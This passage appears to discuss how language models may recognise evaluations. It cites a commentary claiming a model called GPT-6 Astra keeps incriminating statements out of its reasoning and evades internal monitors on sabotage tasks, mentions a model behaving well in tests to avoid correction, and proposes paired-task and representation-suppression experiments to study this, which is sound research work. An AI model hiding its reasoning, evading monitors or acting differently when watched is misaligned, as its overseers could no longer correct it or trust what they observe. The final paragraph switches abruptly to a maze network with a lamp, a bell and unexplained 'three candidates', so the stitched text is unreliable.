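A language model may also behave differently because it recognises that researchers are testing it, and its written reasoning may not show this. According to *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the model can keep incriminating statements out of its reasoning and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The commentary also questions whether some of the model's apparently better-aligned behaviour is good news or a warning sign.

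A model's ability to recognise a test does not by itself favour either explanation. A model that searches for ways to achieve a harmful objective might behave well during a test to avoid correction. A model that has learned to be cautious whenever a prompt resembles a test would also behave well, without any plan. In both cases, the model's behaviour in the test would be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

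Researchers could give the model two versions of the same task, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, with the same possible actions and consequences. If the model pursued a suspected objective in 2% of the test-like runs and 20% of the ordinary-looking ones, combining the results would hide the difference. Researchers could also look for an internal representation of being tested, suppress it, and compare the effect with that of suppressing a random direction of the same size.

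The swap can use harmless objectives, such as filing a document in one folder instead of another, so that the model has little reason to hide what it is doing. If the model responds to a changed objective by finding a new way around a locked folder or a missing permission, it can plan for an objective that researchers can replace. This result would not show which objective the model pursues by default, so the two versions of the task would still be necessary.

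A small maze network presumably has no concept of a test, but the unfamiliar look of the new levels might be enough to disrupt it, since the lamp and the bell were never apart in training. The researchers should therefore include levels that look equally unfamiliar but on which all three candidates predict the same route. If the network also fails on these, its failures on the other levels may be due to unfamiliarity and should not count as evidence for the heuristic.
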